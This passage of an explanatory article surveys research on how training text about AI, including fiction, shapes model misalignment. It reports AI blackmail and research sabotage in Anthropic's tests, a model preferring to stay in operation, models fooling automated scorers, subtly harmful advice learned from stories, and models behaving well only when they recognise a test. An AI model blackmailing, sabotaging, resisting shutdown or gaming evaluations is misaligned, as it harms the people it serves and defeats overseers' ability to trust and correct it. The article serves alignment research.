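Before post-training, the model that had learned little about AI gave fewer misaligned answers than the ordinary one, which is good evidence that some of the removed text makes models answer worse. The evidence from adding bad examples throughout training is weaker. The examples raised the rate of misaligned answers from 45% to 51% on the topics they covered and made no difference on other topics. Both rates are close to the 50% that random choice would produce. Good examples had a far larger effect, which carried over to topics they didn't cover.

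Oddly, after the same post-training as the other models, the one that had learned from bad examples throughout ended at 21%, well below the ordinary model's 34%. Tice and colleagues suggest that a kind of bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model that has already learned it, as other researchers have found with toxic language, but they don't claim to have a full explanation. The same model had also improved early in its second stage of training, while it was still receiving bad examples, and they found no obvious mistake in their set-up that would explain this. Training each model cost about $35,000, and they couldn't afford to repeat the runs to see how much the results varied by chance.

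These results don't show that stories about hostile machines are good for a model. When the bad examples came only in the second stage, the model gave misaligned answers 67% of the time, and after post-training it was still worse than the ordinary model. Old films and novels presumably appear throughout pretraining, which is closer to the case that ended at 21%. But companies select the text for later stages separately, and concentrating such stories there could do more harm.

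The tests also measured only which of two answers a model picked. These models were too weak to carry out a long task with tools, so we don't know whether any of them would have blackmailed Kyle Johnson. When the researchers trained the models further on bad medical advice, reckless financial tips or dangerous suggestions about extreme sports, all of them began to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, a known problem that the good examples did not prevent. One model that had learned from good examples recommended absolute censorship when asked what it would do as ruler of the world.

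### Anthropic's explanation and its remedy

Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations for the blackmail. Post-training might have rewarded such behaviour by mistake, or the behaviour might have been a side effect of training Claude in other skills. The third possibility was that the safety training had gaps, and that in situations it didn't cover, the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining. (Anthropic's shorter account reduces these to two, that post-training caused the behaviour or that it failed to remove it.)

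They think the third explanation is largely right. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations with users, but in the blackmail test the model worked alone and could send emails. Further training in good behaviour reduced the problem slightly, which would be hard to explain if post-training had caused it. On this account, hostile machines in fiction matter mainly because Anthropic's safety training didn't cover the situation. The company's public statement about evil AI on the internet doesn't mention this gap in training.

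The AI's name also made a difference in a related test, where Claude Sonnet 4 had a chance to sabotage cancer research. It did so much less often when the AI in the scenario was called Claude than when it had a randomly chosen name, though the rate was still fairly high. Kutasov and colleagues think the model treats the test as the opening of a dramatic story and acts as an AI in such a story would, and that the name Claude evokes the character it learned in post-training. This is plausible, but post-training had linked good behaviour to that name, so other names might have led to worse behaviour even if the model had never learned from fiction.

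To change the model's expectations of AI, the researchers produced 14 million tokens of stories about well-behaved AIs. They gave a pretrained model Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and act, and prompted the model to write about a superintelligent AI that lives up to the document. None of the stories was designed to be about blackmail. A model trained on the stories and then given ordinary training in conversation behaved significantly better in the tests than one that received the same conversation training without the stories.

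A much larger collection of stories and documents about the constitution reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The documents were written in the style of blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts. The drop therefore reflects the combined effect of the stories and the documents, which headlines about science fiction can easily obscure. Kutasov and colleagues came closest to separating the two effects when they added about 12,000 stories to a set of documents they had already tested. Blackmail and similar behaviour fell further, by a factor of between 1.3 and 3. Many of these stories showed an AI staying calm in difficult conversations and narrated its thoughts. Part of the gain could have come from having more text, and the researchers aren't sure whether the calm mattered or whether any stories about a kind AI would have worked.

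They got an even better result without stories. They first trained Claude on about 10,000 examples in which an AI resists temptations like the ones in the tests. This lowered the average rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of these examples lowered it to about 1%.

The researchers then tried conversations in which the user has the dilemma and Claude gives advice. In one, a security engineer at a power grid asks how far automatic defences should act without human approval. Claude says it shouldn't be the one to choose the limit, and suggests ways to speed up approval while keeping people in the decision. Training on 3 million tokens of such advice worked as well as training on about 85 million tokens of examples in which the AI itself faced temptation.

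This makes it hard to infer what caused the blackmail from what reduced it. Advice about power grids reduced it, but a lack of such advice presumably wasn't why Claude blackmailed people. The success of friendly stories is equally weak evidence that unfriendly ones caused the behaviour. A direct test would be to train a large model without science fiction, give it the same post-training as Claude 4, and repeat the blackmail scenario. Kutasov and colleagues report no such experiment, and say only that the model "most likely" learned what to expect of AIs from science fiction.

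Anthropic says that Claude Haiku 4.5 and the models after it have never resorted to blackmail in this test. The result is weaker evidence for Haiku 4.5, because it had trained on scenarios similar to the test. Sonnet 4.5 had trained on them too, and its blackmail rate was near zero, but it misbehaved in less familiar situations much more often than later models did. Kutasov and colleagues don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewards cheating. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to fool an automated scorer, so better stories might not have helped.

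### How much is due to fiction?

Nobody has measured fiction's share of the effect. Tice and colleagues' word list removed any document that mentioned HAL 9000 or Skynet, but also any that mentioned OpenAI or large language models. It removed about 9% of the text from the main stage of pretraining, including a news report about a public meeting in Pittsburgh on the ethics of military AI. The documents they added also mixed research papers and news articles with passages of science fiction and summaries of film plots. The fall from 45% to 31% might be due mostly to films, or to journalism, or to the work of people who study AI risk.

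Tice and colleagues tested stories by themselves, but only stories about good machines. For one set, they rewrote out-of-copyright novels such as *Huckleberry Finn* to include a cheerful and loyal AI companion. The other set had nearly 29,000 stories about a virtuous being with an invented name. Both sets worked much less well than the documents about high-stakes decisions. Most of a novel is about scenery, plot and other characters, so a model learns little about AI from each page. The documents also resembled the test questions far more closely than the stories did.

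Anthropic's stories may have worked better because they were based on a detailed account of how Claude should behave, and because Claude is a much more capable model. But if a model generally learns less from a story than from a direct description of the same length, the same should be true of stories about hostile machines. A research paper listing ways an AI might deceive its developers could then do more harm, page for page, than a novel about a robot war. No published experiment has compared the two.

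In 2023, Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic used a mathematical method to estimate which training passages had most influenced a model's answers. For an answer in which the model preferred to stay in operation, the top passage was a script featuring HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The next was about a man dying of thirst, face to face with a snake. The model seems to have drawn on both a story about a machine and a story about a human who doesn't want to die. Removing every fictional AI from the training text would leave the second kind of story.

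Stories with only human characters can change how an AI assistant behaves. *Story Imprinting* (2026) trained OpenAI's model GPT-4.1 on 6,000 very short stories in which one person helps another. In 100 of them, someone insults the helper, who then gives subtly harmful advice in a friendly tone. The trained model gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations where the user insulted it and in none where the user stayed polite. A model trained only on the harmless stories did so in 0.9% of the conversations with insults.

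The assistant also learned more from characters who resembled it. In another experiment, helpful characters began to talk about bees whenever someone told them not to do something, while dismissive characters talked about crows. The assistant picked up the bee habit more often than the crow habit. If the same is true of fictional machines, HAL would be a worse influence than Skynet, because HAL is a polite and competent assistant until it turns on the crew. Iago might be a worse influence than either, because he ruins Othello with friendly advice.

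These are guesses, since the researchers did not test famous machines or Shakespeare. Their stories had hardly any plot, and the models were trained on them in a concentrated batch after all other training. A real novel is a tiny part of the pretraining text, and its effect could be too small to detect.

### When later training overrides the stories

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), Baines, Bostock and colleagues examined how well what a model learns from documents survives later training. They invented a world in which a model assigns ships and crews to trade routes. One version of the model first learned from documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of fair rules, and another from documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. Both then trained on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice.

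When the motives later conflicted, the model that had learned about the charter followed it 90% of the time. The researchers then repeated the training, but this time 164 of the practice examples, or 2%, clearly favoured profit. The resulting model followed the charter only 13% of the time, despite having learned from 190 million tokens of documents about it. In conversation it still endorsed the charter about as often as before, so asking about its values would not have revealed the change.

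Documents were also a poor way to teach the model rules it never practised. In another experiment, the practice examples covered only five of the charter's seven rules. The largest model followed the other two 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that had never learned about the charter. This is an improvement, but far from reliable obedience. Baines and colleagues conclude that there isn't enough public evidence that such documents can solve the main difficulties in aligning powerful AI. They add that AI companies may use better methods than those in the study.

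Their results seem to conflict with Anthropic's, since Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of their documents survived further training and even grew. But that training also rewarded harmless behaviour, so it pushed the model in the same direction as the documents, whereas the 164 examples in the trading experiment pushed against its documents.

Bad lessons should have the same weakness. Documents favouring profit also lost much of their influence when 2% of the practice examples favoured the charter, and profitable choices fell from 92% to 46%. Baines and colleagues didn't test stories about hostile AI, but their results suggest that clear examples in post-training could undo much of what a model learns from such stories. In the study by Tice and colleagues, however, the effects of bad examples added late did survive post-training. The safety training in that post-training mostly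 taught models to refuse dangerous or offensive requests, and had little to do with deception or seeking power. Claude 4 had a similar gap in its training when it failed the blackmail test. Pretraining, including any fiction in it, probably matters most in situations that post-training doesn't cover.

### Should companies filter the stories out?

Transformer describes several options for companies if the problem proves serious. They could remove text about villainous AI before training, or keep it but label it as bad so that the model learns not to imitate it. They could also add many stories about good machines. One organisation has received a $5,000 grant to explore an "AI fiction publishing house". In some of their experiments, Tice and colleagues used hundreds of thousands of stories curated by a group called Hyperstition.

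Filtering has drawbacks. The list that Tice and colleagues used removed much harmless writing, and they say it would probably be unsuitable for a commercial model. A model that knows nothing about how AI systems go wrong would also be less useful to people trying to prevent such failures. Tice and colleagues' documents about good behaviour often show an AI considering a harmful option and explaining why it won't take it. A model can't learn that reasoning from text that never mentions the option.

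There is a better case for removing practical details about security from training data. Alek Westover of Redwood Research argues that a misaligned model that had to work out how to get past security measures itself would be more likely to make a mistake and get caught. Published tests may already be helping models recognise when they are being tested, and a model that recognises a test may behave well only while it lasts. In some evaluations, Claude Sonnet 4 inferred less than 10% of the time that researchers were testing it, whereas Sonnet 4.5 said so explicitly more than 80% of the time, probably because it had seen similar tests in training.

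These findings give novelists little reason to stop writing about dangerous machines. Tice and colleagues trained two models on the same ordinary web text, including text about HAL and Skynet. The model also trained on their examples of good AI behavior gave misaligned answers only 9% of the time, compared with 45% for the model without them. Filtering out the other text about AI brought only a small further improvement, and most of that disappeared after post-training.
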